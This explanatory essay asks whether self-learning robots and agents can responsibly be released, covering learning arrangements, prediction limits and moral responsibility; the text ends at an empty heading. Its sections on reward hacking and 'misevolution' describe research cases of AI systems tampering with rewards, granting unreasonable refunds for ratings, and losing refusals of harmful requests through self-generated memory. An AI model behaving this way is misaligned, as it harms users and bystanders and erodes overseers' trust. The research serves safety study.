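# Can self-learning autonomous machines be responsibly released into society? The arguments for and against

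## What is a self-learning machine, and do robots now in use keep learning?

A self-learning machine is a physical machine, such as a robot or a driverless car, that acts without step-by-step human commands and whose own experience has a lasting effect on its behaviour. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone can responsibly put such machines among people. One of the best-known examples in that argument is an imaginary accident with a toy dog.

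In 1999 Sony began selling a robot dog called AIBO, which could learn new words and, in experiments, new ways of walking, for instance when its built-in gait worked badly on deep carpet. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked readers to imagine an advanced version that keeps adjusting its walk in the owner's flat. It learns by trial and error to gallop, because galloping reduces friction with the floor and so saves battery power. One day it gallops into a small child and injures him. Nobody at the factory programmed the gallop, and the parents never asked for it. Matthias conceded in a footnote that his dog needed modifications that no shop sold, though he thought the manufacturer could easily make them.

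Critics say it is unacceptable to release self-learning machines because nobody can foresee what they will learn or fairly be blamed for the harm they cause. Defenders answer that limits on learning, staged trials, liability rules and the power to stop a machine can keep the risk at a level society may reasonably accept.

Whether a robot counts as self-learning depends on what "learning" means and when it happens. Many robots that people call learning machines stopped learning before they left the factory.

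### How a machine learns

Most robots that learn do so with an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, Vallor and Bekey (2017) give the example of a car whose network takes in readings of speed, position, light and road conditions, and outputs commands to the steering wheel and accelerator. The weights determine which commands follow from which readings, and the network learns by changing them. Engineers call the resulting rule for turning sensor readings into actions a policy.

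There are two main ways to change the weights. In one, a trainer supplies example inputs, each paired with the desired output. An algorithm measures the difference between the network's output and the desired one, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the network gives good answers to inputs similar to those it trained on.

In reinforcement learning, the machine learns from rewards, without anyone supplying the right answer. It tries something, a scoring rule rates the result, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The imaginary dog learns its gallop this way, and a score that counted battery life but ignored collisions would be enough to produce it. The method also requires mistakes, because a machine that never tries a worse action cannot discover a better one. Matthias emphasized this point, arguing that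 reinforcement learning makes error a normal part of how a product works rather than a defect.

### Frozen machines, gated updates and learning in the field

Neither method determines whether the weights keep changing after the sale. In a frozen machine, the makers fix the weights after training and before release. Such a machine can still respond flexibly to its surroundings. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robots that improve after release, describes a controller called SplitAdapter that helps a humanoid robot carry unfamiliar loads. SplitAdapter estimates the object's mass and adjusts the robot's movements to suit. With a 6 kg load, which was outside its training range, it completed the full task in 93.3 per cent of trials, compared with 60 per cent for a simpler design. The weights stay the same throughout, so carrying the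 load makes no lasting change to the robot.

Under gated updates, machines in use collect data, and engineers train a new version on it. Someone must check and approve the new version before it takes effect. The machine may change a great deal over a year, but it runs a fixed version between updates.

A machine that learns in the field changes its behaviour during operation, without anyone outside approving each change. This was already ordinary in 2004, when Matthias reported that tall office buildings regularly used lifts that adapt to traffic. In his example, a tower has ninety floors, sixteen lifts and a week-long conference on floor 34. The control system learns to keep idle lifts waiting on that floor, and has to unlearn this when the conference ends. It can learn and unlearn this only by experimenting in the building with real passengers. In his worst case, an executive waits half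 an hour and misses a meeting.

Writers on the ethics of robots often fail to distinguish these arrangements. Matthias defines his subject as machines that change their own rules during operation, yet one of his four cases is a program that finds lung cancer cells in microscope images, and he describes no learning after it is installed. Vallor and Bekey write of a car fine-tuning its network "in the wild", with Tesla's Autopilot as their example, but do not specify whether each car changes itself or the company changes all of them. The difference affects what tests can establish. If a machine is frozen before release, tests at that stage examine the same machine that people will meet. With gated updates, engineers can repeat the tests for every version. If a machine learns in the field, tests before release examine only its starting point.

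### When does a change count?

Nguyen and colleagues, most of them at Kyung Hee University in South Korea, offer three tests for what they call self-evolution. First, experience must drive the change, and the change should address a particular weakness. Experience includes the robot's own attempts, data it generates for itself and feedback from people. Second, the change must be persistent, altering the system and not just its momentary behaviour, a test that SplitAdapter fails. Third, the change must be autonomous, meaning that the robot has some mechanism for starting its own exploration, reflection or reconfiguration.

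They also separate two timescales. At any moment, in their notation, a state *s* describes the robot, covering its policy, perception, memory, planning routines and the condition of its body. In the fast loop, which runs in milliseconds to seconds, the state stays fixed and the policy π turns each observation *x* into an action *a*:

a = π(x)

In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, accumulated experience changes the state itself:

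s(τ+1) = E(s(τ), e(τ), θ(τ))

Here τ counts the updates, *e* is the experience collected since the last update, E is the procedure that makes the update, and θ holds that procedure's settings, which can also change. A frozen machine has only the fast loop. With gated updates, the new state replaces the old one only after a decision to allow it, while learning in the field lets the slow loop run without that decision.

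The autonomy test is the hardest of the three to apply. It concerns who starts the learning, not who steers the robot. Nguyen and colleagues also recognise a "passive" form of self-evolution, triggered by outside data and control, and they mark more than half of the methods in their overview as passive. For the question of release, experience and persistence seem to matter more than autonomy. Someone standing in a robot's path has much more reason to care whether anyone checked last night's update than whether the robot or a server scheduled it.

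Some of the philosophical literature discusses a more ambitious kind of machine. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes several grades. An automated system, such as a driverless underground train, follows set sequences and learns nothing. An autonomous robot works out how to reach a goal it is given, and a more advanced one also sets its own sub-goals. At the top is the open-ended learner, whose ongoing task is to learn as much as possible. The paper calls that level of autonomy remote from what applied robotics requires, since companies mostly build robots for a specific purpose. A robot free to learn any skill is therefore a research project for now, though van Lier and colleagues think the techniques may prove useful where tasks are vague or surroundings keep changing.

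### What robots in use do in late 2026

The debate over self-learning machines hardly concerns most robots now in use. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots at around 5 million and describe most robots in use as single-purpose machines that repeatedly paint cars or assemble circuit boards. Humanoids are few by comparison. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and around 82,000 are projected for 2026. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most humanoid systems train offline and do not keep learning afterwards, and most robots discard much of the experience they gather.

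Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of gated updates, although the documents are the operator's own. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from Alphabet's taxi company Waymo, describes two training cycles. In one, the driving software practises in simulation and receives rewards and penalties. In the other, a separate AI model called the Critic flags poor driving in the records of driverless trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the software on them and tests the result in simulation. The new version goes into the cars only once Waymo has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the same sequence and adds that expert human judgement supplements the measurements used in deployment decisions.

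Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) presents twelve acceptance criteria, which the company applies to safety-relevant software updates as well as to new cities and new vehicles, and gives a Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board a role in the decision. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the board consists of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. By Waymo's account, then, these updates are reviewed before release, but the reviewers work for the company that wants to release them. Presumably they also decide which updates count as safety-relevant. Maps are a partial exception, because Waymo describes an AI-driven system that updates them continuously. The information a car acts on can therefore change between releases even if its way of driving does not.

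It is harder to tell whether home humanoids keep learning, because their makers use the word "learning" loosely. *Redwood AI* (2025), from the American company 1X, presents a model for its humanoid NEO that trains on both successes and failures, "allowing NEO to learn from every interaction". That description would fit gated updates just as well as learning in the field. 1X announced another model in January 2026, and eWeek's *How 1X Is Teaching Its Humanoid Robot to Learn on Its Own* (2026) explained that this model lets NEO learn from internet-scale video. Such video is not the robot's own experience, and a robot trained on it could have stopped learning entirely by the time it reached a customer.

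That month 1X (2026) was offering early buyers a NEO for $20,000, with priority delivery during the year. In October *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reported that the $20,000 NEO works under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset. NEO is not acting on its own while a person steers it, though its software may later learn from the session. None of this shows a home robot that changes its own behaviour while in use.

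It is also hard to tell which arrangement warehouse and delivery robots use. Rachman and colleagues mention robots that sort goods and move pallets, but don't explain how the robots' software changes. The closest detailed evidence comes from experimental fleets doing shop and packing work, and those fleets lack the gate.

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment with sixteen two-armed robots made by AgiBot. The robots shared one policy across eight tasks, including restocking grocery shelves, packing shoes and brewing tea. After each attempt, a robot uploaded a record of its actions, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. A central computer used these records to train a second network, the critic, which estimates how promising an action is. It then adjusted the shared policy to favour actions that the critic rated highly. Every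 50 training steps, it sent the new policy to the whole fleet, and each robot loaded it between attempts. The slow loop, which Nguyen and colleagues say takes hours to months, was completed within a four-hour session.

On the four long tasks, where evaluators scored each step, the version that learned during deployment averaged 0.91, against 0.79 for the same system without that stage. An operator took over whenever an attempt seemed to need correction, and those corrections went into the training data. The operators supervised the robots' actions, but the published algorithm has no step at which anyone inspects a new policy before the robots run it. Wang and colleagues present the speed of this process as an advantage over the slower cycle of collecting data, training and then deploying.

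*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment from October 2026 that went further, using up to 96 robots. Their starting policy came from human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people gave no further examples of what to do, but marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. Successful attempts went into a shared store. When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end, searched the store for the most similar stretches of successful attempts, and gave those stretches extra weight in the next round of training. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. Here too, the training loop returns updated policies to the fleet with no step for approving each one.

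Both experiments used a fixed list of tasks with operators on hand, conditions very different from those in a family flat. Their scores also measure finished tasks, and a robot can finish more tasks without being any safer to stand next to. Still, they remove one reason to treat Matthias's dog as a fantasy, as does an earlier experiment called DayDreamer, which Nguyen and colleagues describe. In that experiment, a four-legged robot learned to roll over, stand and walk from scratch in about an hour, training on the physical machine without a simulator. It then took ten minutes to learn to cope with being pushed.

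The dog learns only from its own experience with its battery and carpet, while robots in the fleets also learn from one another. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports final tests on two robots that had contributed no training data, so all their improvement over the starting policy came from other robots' attempts. The policy ran on cloud servers, which returned actions to the robots along with a record of the policy version that produced them. If a robot in such a fleet hurt someone, the behaviour at fault might have originated with a different robot, in another building and under another operator.

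### Blame, compensation and prevention

Asking who is responsible for the child's injury raises several questions, one of which is about blame. For Matthias, holding a person responsible means expecting her to explain what she intended and believed, or regarding her as a fair target of resentment, censure or praise. He thinks this is just only if she knew the relevant facts and had suitable control over what happened. He argues that with learning machines there may be nobody who meets that condition, which would leave a "responsibility gap".

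Who pays for the child's treatment is a separate question, because someone can have a duty to compensate without being to blame. An insurer could pay the family in full even if everyone agreed that no one had acted wrongly. Matthias points out that when an accident is nobody's fault, societies use insurance and taxation to spread the cost. Even so, he chose to treat moral and legal responsibility together and to separate them only where he had to, which makes the responsibility gap he describes look wider than it may be. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) name moral responsibility and liability side by side when they consider the limits on predicting and explaining what learning robots do.

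The duty to provide safeguards also applies before anybody is hurt. Vallor and Bekey ask what safeguards should be in place and who should provide them, and their candidates include lawmakers, manufacturers, individual programmers, consumer groups and insurers. Someone might have had a duty to limit the dog's speed around children even if nobody could have guessed that it would start galloping.

How the dog learns affects all of these questions. If its learning was frozen before sale, the gallop was already in the product, and a long enough test might have found it. If its updates were gated, somebody approved the version that gallops. If the dog learned to gallop in the flat, nobody decided on the gallop, and the last human decision was to let the dog keep learning there.

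## Why can nobody fully predict what a learning machine will do?

Someone might have predicted the dog's gallop even though nobody chose it. Matthias argues that the makers of such machines cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, and his responsibility gap depends on that claim. Learning machines are hard to predict for several reasons, some of which apply equally to machines that stopped learning before anyone bought them.

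### How the programmer loses control

A person who writes an ordinary program specifies the machine's behaviour line by line. She can read the whole program and change a single statement. If the machine misbehaves, the mistake is hers, and she can find it and fix it. Matthias calls this programmer a coder and shows how much control she gives up with each newer technique he examines.

The programmer of an expert system, such as one that diagnoses motor faults, gives up little control. She writes down facts and rules, and although she may not know the order in which the program searches for conclusions, she can read every rule and correct a wrong one. She cannot do this with a neural network, because its knowledge consists of a large table of weights, and no entry in the table stands for "slow down near children". She can find out what the network has learned only by feeding it test inputs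 and watching the outputs, and she cannot inspect the weights to check what it has failed to learn.

Even those tests go out of date if the machine keeps learning while in use. In genetic programming, the computer breeds programs by recombining them and keeping the best performers, so the programmer doesn't write the code herself. The machine may also be out of her sight when it goes wrong. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, each with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses them to steer. If it drives into a hole, that is partly because of data it gathered on Mars, long after the programmer finished her work. By then she has gone from coder to "creator of software organisms", and the machine's surroundings determine much of the behavior she once controlled.

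Matthias adds that a machine learning by trial and error must make mistakes, even if engineers can prove that it will eventually settle on the best behaviour. But it need not make them among people. In Nguyen and colleagues' TTT-Parkour system, a humanoid robot scans unfamiliar terrain and its policy then practises on a simulated copy, so the falls happen in the simulator. Scanning, rebuilding and retraining take less than ten minutes. Waymo's taxis drive with a policy that stays fixed between releases, although Matthias expected that machines would have to learn during operation to be useful in practice.

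### What a mathematical guarantee covers

If testing is the only way to find out what a network has learned, the next question is how much testing is enough. Valiant (1984) founded the mathematical study of this question in *A Theory of the Learnable* by treating learning as acquiring knowledge "in the absence of explicit programming". His framework is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

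Suppose a robot must learn a yes-or-no rule, such as whether it is safe to move forward. It has a finite set H of candidate rules, and |H| is the number of rules in the set. It sees N examples, each with the correct answer, and picks a rule that gets all of them right. The engineer chooses two tolerances. The first, ε, is the highest error rate she will accept on new cases. The second, δ, is the highest acceptable chance that training yields a rule worse than that. The learned rule is then "probably" (with probability at least 1 − δ) "approximately correct" (wrong in at most a share ε of cases) if

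N ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

The lecture notes *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (Karlin, 2017) give a short proof. A rule is bad if it errs in at least a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and all N right with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all N right is at most |H|e^(−εN). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for N gives the bound.

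With about a million candidate rules (2^20), ln|H| is about 13.86. If the engineer accepts an error rate (ε) of 1 per cent and a 1 per cent chance (δ) of a worse rule, ln(1/δ) is about 4.61, and the robot needs only 100 × 18.47, or 1,847 examples. But a robot that makes 1,000 such choices a day may still make ten errors a day on average without breaking the guarantee. Cutting this to one error in 1,000 days requires an ε of one in a million and about 18.5 million examples. Both error rates are upper limits, and a real robot may do much better.

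They also assume that the set contains a perfect rule. When it may not, Karlin gives a larger bound, N ≥ (1/2ε²) ln(2|H|/δ). The same tolerances then require about 95,800 examples, which establish only that the error rate seen in training is within one percentage point of the true one. Both bounds are much larger for neural networks because they can express so many rules. A tiny network with a million weights of 16 bits each has up to 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and even the smaller bound would require about 1.1 billion examples. Karlin notes that there are tighter ways to measure a set of rules than counting them, so this number mostly shows how little can be guaranteed with the simple formula.

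Marino and Tamburrini asked whether results like these could support a promise in a robot's user manual that it will behave in a certain way under normal conditions. They thought not, for reasons that would remain even with more examples. The bound limits how often the robot errs, but not how serious the errors are. Ten errors a day could be ten dropped spoons or ten collisions with a child. Rare errors can also be far from the right answer. Vallor and Bekey recall that IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, yet answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. They call unforeseen outputs of this kind "a rare but virtually ineradicable possibility".

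Marino and Tamburrini also doubt that anyone can check the assumptions. The mathematics assumes that the answers in the training examples are correct, but real data contain mistakes. It also assumes that the rules the machine can choose from include a good approximation of the right one. Nobody can write down the right rule for telling tigers from other things in photographs, so nobody can check whether any of the available rules comes close to it. In practice, engineers set aside some examples for a final test. A good result is evidence that the rule works, but a rule can fit both the training and the test examples better than it fits the world, which is called overfitting. In one study Marino and Tamburrini cite, with five tasks and noisy data, overfitting cut the accuracy of a simple learning method by 10 to 25 per cent on most problems.

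All of this depends on the assumption that the examples are representative. *PAC Learning*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, formally assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of situation turn up equally often in both. This is often false for a robot that leaves the factory. Marino and Tamburrini think the assumption is as hard to justify as any other inference from past to future, and they link it to the philosophical problem of induction.

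### When the world or the body changes

Engineers call the difference between training conditions and actual conditions "distribution shift". Nguyen and colleagues list several causes, including new objects and users, worn hardware, outdated knowledge, and growing demands on the robot's abilities.

Recent experiments have measured the effect in vision-language-action models, the large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Many of the experiments use LIBERO, a collection of simulated handling tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied the conditions and found models most vulnerable to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. Rewording the instructions caused the second-smallest drop in performance, contrary to what the researchers expected. According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), which draws on those results, moving the camera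 could cut success rates from over 90 per cent to below 30. The models work from flat images with no information about where the camera is, so they come to depend on the viewpoints they trained with.

In November 2026, *LIBERO-MOR* reported that models kept only about 50 to 65 per cent of their normal success rate under a wider range of disturbances. An extra object nearby did fairly little harm. Errors in the robot's information about the position of its own hand did much more, leaving 39 per cent of normal performance on average across seven models, while delayed movements left 48 per cent. Normal test scores did not predict which model would cope better. AVA-VLA scored 95 per cent to CogACT's 94 in undisturbed conditions, but 50 per cent to CogACT's 58 under disturbances. Researchers chose these simulated disturbances to cause trouble, so the results are not failure rates for a robot in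 a kitchen. They do suggest that a high laboratory score is weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

A robot's behavior also depends on its body, which wears out. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that slight motor calibration errors or delays caused large failures later in a task. After one wrong movement, the robot could not recover, because its training demonstrations rarely showed recovery from mistakes. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) trained controllers for a four-legged robot on healthy motors, then tested them on degraded ones without retraining. Three of the controllers had survival rates of 0.57 to 0.70. Controllers of the same three designs, trained on degraded motors and tested on healthy ones, all had survival rates of 1.00.

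Training a machine to cope with wear helps a great deal, at least against the kinds of wear included in the training, but even then it doesn't always work. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), training for weak joints raised the average score of a two-legged robot called Cassie from 3.94 to 40.50 under heavy degradation. But across all the conditions tested on Cassie, the specially trained controller failed to beat the ordinary one in about one case in six.

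### Losing old skills

A machine that keeps learning could in principle adapt to a worn joint or a moved camera. But its skills all share the same weights, so training on a new task can overwrite what an old task depended on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting on physical robot arms. The team collected 500 human demonstrations for each of five one-armed tasks and 300 for each of five two-armed tasks, which ranged from stacking objects to folding clothes. They trained a large model on the tasks one after another and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with partial credit. Models that each learned a single one-armed task averaged 86.9, while the model that learned all five in sequence averaged 31.4 at the end. That model scored 20 and 0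 on the first two tasks but 85 on the last, so testing only the newest skill would not have revealed the problem. On the two-armed tasks, sequential training averaged 38.3, compared with 88.0 for separate training.

Experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training, raised both averages to 97.2. But when only 5 per cent of the training batches came from the stored examples, scores on earlier tasks fell by about 21 points on average.

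Despite its title, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) mostly agrees with Zhu and colleagues. In its simulated tests, two large models forgot almost nothing when they replayed a fifth of the old data, and fairly little with 2 per cent. Without replay, success rates on earlier tasks in one group fell by about 70 and 75 percentage points. A little retraining quickly restored skills that seemed lost, so the knowledge had not entirely gone. Zhu and colleagues report worse forgetting on real robot arms than earlier simulations had suggested. In both papers, though, severe forgetting comes from training on new tasks alone, which engineers can avoid if they keep the old data.

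A robot learning in somebody's home may not have that data, or may not be instructed to rehearse the skills that matter most. Both papers measured skills such as folding and stacking, not caution around people, which a robot might rarely practise. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a robot should discard some knowledge, such as the calibration of a part that a technician has replaced.

### Rewards that miss the aim

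Even if the robot forgets nothing, its body is sound and its surroundings stay the same, it may still learn the wrong thing, because it learns to increase a score that only stands in for what people want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Sometimes the score itself is at fault, as with the dog's gallop. In other cases the score is reasonable, but a glitch or loophole in the surroundings lets the machine skip the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task and a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

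Whether a machine finds such a trick can depend on luck. In one experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated robot could tamper with its own reward by staying in a certain region. It hardly ever discovered this through random movements, but a standard learning algorithm consistently found the trick if the robot's target happened to fall inside the region in even one training episode. Two identical robots could therefore learn to behave differently because of where a target was once placed. In another experiment, a simulated sensor fault added a bonus whenever the robot moved fast and made contact with great force, and the robot ended up worse at its real task than one trained without the fault. A faulty sensor can thus change what a machine learns to pursue as well as what it perceives.

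A version of the problem also arises when a robot learns partly inside a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's possible actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls such a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real world would rank them the other way round. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The proof shows that wrong rankings exist, but not that a given robot will act on one or that the result would be dangerous. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead a robot can plan while avoiding a milder form of exploitability.

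### Misevolution

Each of these problems has a known mechanism that engineers can look for. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly what happens to safety when a system improves itself through ordinary use and nobody is trying to corrupt it. They called harmful drift of this kind misevolution and were the first to study it systematically. They tested only software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer, and not robots. They looked at four things such an agent can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

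To test changes to the model, researchers compared systems before and after training on tasks that the systems had largely generated themselves. Safety scores fell in every system trained on its own data. After training itself, one agent that operates a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites.

The memory results are more striking because the model's weights never changed. After a coding agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and stored strategies from its attempts, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. In a second test, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of users, and researchers checked it on ten questions after every ten rounds. It stayed safe until round 60, then became sharply less safe. Shortly before this, according to the records, it had granted an unreasonable refund,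 received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The test covered one model and ten questions, so the exact shape of the curve means little. But the case shows how a single highly rated interaction can change later behaviour, and a test at round 50 would have missed the change.

The workflow test began with an agent that simply wrote an answer. Twenty rounds of automatic improvement turned this into a process that wrote three answers and combined them. After this seemingly harmless change, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, because the final step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most dangerous. To test tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which a program written for the first task might be unsafe to reuse in the second. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent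 of cases on average. This figure is weaker evidence of misevolution than the others, because there was no earlier, safer state to compare it with. It may only show that the models wrote insecure programs. Simple remedies, such as telling the coding agent to treat memories as references and not as rules, helped but did not restore the original level of safety.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to robots by including simulated household tasks. The agents stored experience from harmless tasks only, and the researchers then measured how often they followed dangerous household instructions. All seven models complied more often than before. The rate rose from 21.2 to 29.0 per cent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and from 24.5 to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers replaced the memories with other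 text of the same length, the rates stayed near their original level, so the content of the memories caused the increase. The models did not recover in longer runs.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent learns how to act from memories of successful tasks, but never learns when to hold back. They examined the household cases in which GPT-4o had switched from safe to unsafe. About half involved a step, such as lighting something, that was harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one. In about a quarter, the agent had previously been safe only because formatting errors in its output stopped it from completing tasks, and the memories had mainly corrected those errors.

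How far this applies to physical machines is uncertain. A robot that only learns to walk better has no habit of refusing requests, so it can't lose one. But home robots that take spoken instructions use similar models, and the household results give some reason to expect the same drift there. Nguyen and colleagues note that robots, unlike software agents, also have bodies that change through wear and repair, and their software has to adapt to those changes.

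### Unpredictable in detail, bounded in kind

Defenders of learning machines can accept most of this and still argue that nobody needs to predict a machine's every action, only the range of harm it can do. Matthias considered a statistical version of this reply in a footnote, using the example of someone who knows that 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their best performance. He answered that a statistic does not guarantee against errors and so cannot help decide who is responsible. He may be right, but the statistic would still be useful to someone deciding whether to install the lifts.

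Statistics alone don't answer Marino and Tamburrini's objection, because a low error rate doesn't show how bad the errors are. Physical limits answer it better because they restrict the harm a machine can do, whatever it learns. If a lift's learning controls only where the empty cars wait, the worst thing it can learn is to keep people waiting. If the toy dog is light and its motors are weak, any gait it learns should also do little harm. Vallor and Bekey draw a similar contrast between a security robot in a shopping centre, which might bruise a toddler's foot, and a two-ton self-learning machine travelling at motorway speed.

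This reply works only when something other than the learned policy sets the limit, and only for some jobs. A car too slow to kill anyone would be of little use. In a home, weak motors prevent some injuries but not others, since turning on a stove takes very little force. The reply therefore makes a good case for the lift, a fair one for the dog and a poor one for a general household robot.

Freezing a machine before release removes only some of its unpredictability. A frozen network is as unreadable as any other, and the mathematical guarantees leave out the same things. If its reward was wrong during training, the flaw is now permanent, though testers can search for it in a machine that no longer changes. Distribution shift and wear may affect a frozen machine more severely, because it cannot adapt. Freezing does prevent trial and error among people, forgetting after release, and the kind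 of drift that Shao and colleagues found, but only if the makers freeze everything that shapes behaviour. The coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests had fixed weights throughout, and only its memory changed.

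## Is anyone morally responsible when a learning machine causes harm?

If nobody can predict in detail what a learning machine will do, it may be unfair to blame anyone when it hurts somebody. Matthias turned this thought into an argument in 2004, and philosophers have been attacking and repairing it ever since. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody who designs, makes, owns or uses a learning machine can adequately predict what it will do.
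2. People cannot control a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict.
3. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had adequate control over it and knowledge of it.
4. There is nobody else to hold responsible.

Therefore, when a learning machine causes harm, nobody is responsible for it.

Philosophers call the third premise the control condition. The argument concerns blame, not compensation. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to blame a person has to reject at least one of them.

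### An injury in a hallway

Suppose a home robot learns while in use and is rewarded for finishing chores quickly. The mother of the family bought it and switched on its learning. Everyone in the house steps aside when it comes down the hallway, so after some weeks it has learned to take the corner at full speed. Then, while an elderly neighbour is visiting, the father sends the robot to fetch tea. The neighbour doesn't know she is supposed to step aside, and the robot hits her as it comes round the corner, breaking her hip.

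The designer wrote the learning algorithm and chose the reward. She can say that both worked as intended and that the habit came from data the robot gathered in a house she has never seen. Matthias gives the programmer of his Mars vehicle much the same defence, adding that the programmer could reasonably assume that similar ground would produce similar pictures.

The company that made the robot has a subtler excuse. Matthias argues that an operating manual transfers control from maker to operator by describing what the device will do in normal use. Someone who burns down his own house with a candle is responsible for the fire because everybody knows how candles burn, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because candles are not supposed to explode. The manual could not list the robot's new habit, so the mother never accepted it when she put the robot to work. But the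 habit was not a malfunction either, because the company sold the robot as one that learns.

The father only asked for tea. Perhaps he could have followed the robot around, ready to press the stop button. Matthias replies that a person cannot supervise a machine that knows more than he does or acts too fast for him, and that nobody would need the machine if a human expert could supervise it all day.

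The robot itself might also be held responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, rules this out for now, arguing that holding something responsible is pointless unless people's reactions can affect it. The chapter adds that sensation would not be enough, since a dog feels pain and nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. The philosopher Daniel Tigard is more open to the idea and suggests that machines might one day learn from the consequences of their mistakes, much as they learn from rewards. But correcting a robot is different from blaming it, since a robot that loses reward after a collision may drive more slowly without owing anyone an apology.

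The designer chose a reward for speed, the company decided to let the robot learn in people's homes, and the parents may well have noticed it getting faster, so their excuses are reasonable only up to a point. Matthias allows in a footnote that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it at all, if the manual does not properly advertise the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but many of his critics treat it as the main one.

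### Does responsibility require control?

Marino and Tamburrini think Matthias overstretches the control condition, because people routinely answer for things they do not control. Parents sometimes answer for damage their children do, pet owners for their pets and factory owners for their workers. For manufacturers, the Latin maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda* means roughly that whoever takes the benefits takes the burdens. Dealing with such cases starts from which kinds of damage society can tolerate and how to distribute the compensation, rather than from a clear chain of causes.

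This only half answers Matthias. Marino and Tamburrini themselves say that the alleged gap concerns only moral responsibility, yet they fill it with a different concept, liability. That might get the neighbour's hospital bill paid, but she still would not know whether she has anyone to resent. Their examples also differ on whether the liable person is at fault. A factory owner may have to pay for a worker's mistake without having done anything wrong. But they describe parents as answering for their children when the parents have failed to provide adequate education, care or surveillance, which is a fault the parents could have avoided.

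The Cambridge chapter has a better counterexample, because it is about blame. A driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She has no control during the seizure, but the chapter concludes that she is still responsible because she knew of the risk, was able to weigh it and chose to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace the blame from the harm back to an earlier choice. The chapter makes the same argument about a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a driverless car. Neither can know when or where an accident will happen, but the kinds of accident are limited, and the user should have considered them beforehand.

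Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object to a similar argument by Taddeo and Blanchard. They say that knowing something might go wrong does not make a person responsible when it does. Someone who goes on holiday knows that she might be mugged or that her plane might crash, and nobody would blame her for either. The comparison is imperfect because the traveller mostly risks harm to herself, while the robot's owner puts other people at risk. But a careful driver also knows that a child might run out in front of her car. If one does, and she has no chance to stop, few people would blame her for choosing to drive.

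Knowing about a risk does not by itself make someone blameworthy, nor does lacking control at the moment of harm by itself excuse them. The driver with epilepsy differs from the careful driver because the risk she took was unreasonable. If a doctor had cleared her after years without a seizure, she would look much more like the careful driver. The control condition remains fairly plausible if it also covers earlier choices, but it then excuses far fewer people than Matthias supposed. To show that no one is responsible, he would have to show that nobody had adequate control over whether a robot like that was in the hallway.

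### Blame for releasing the machine

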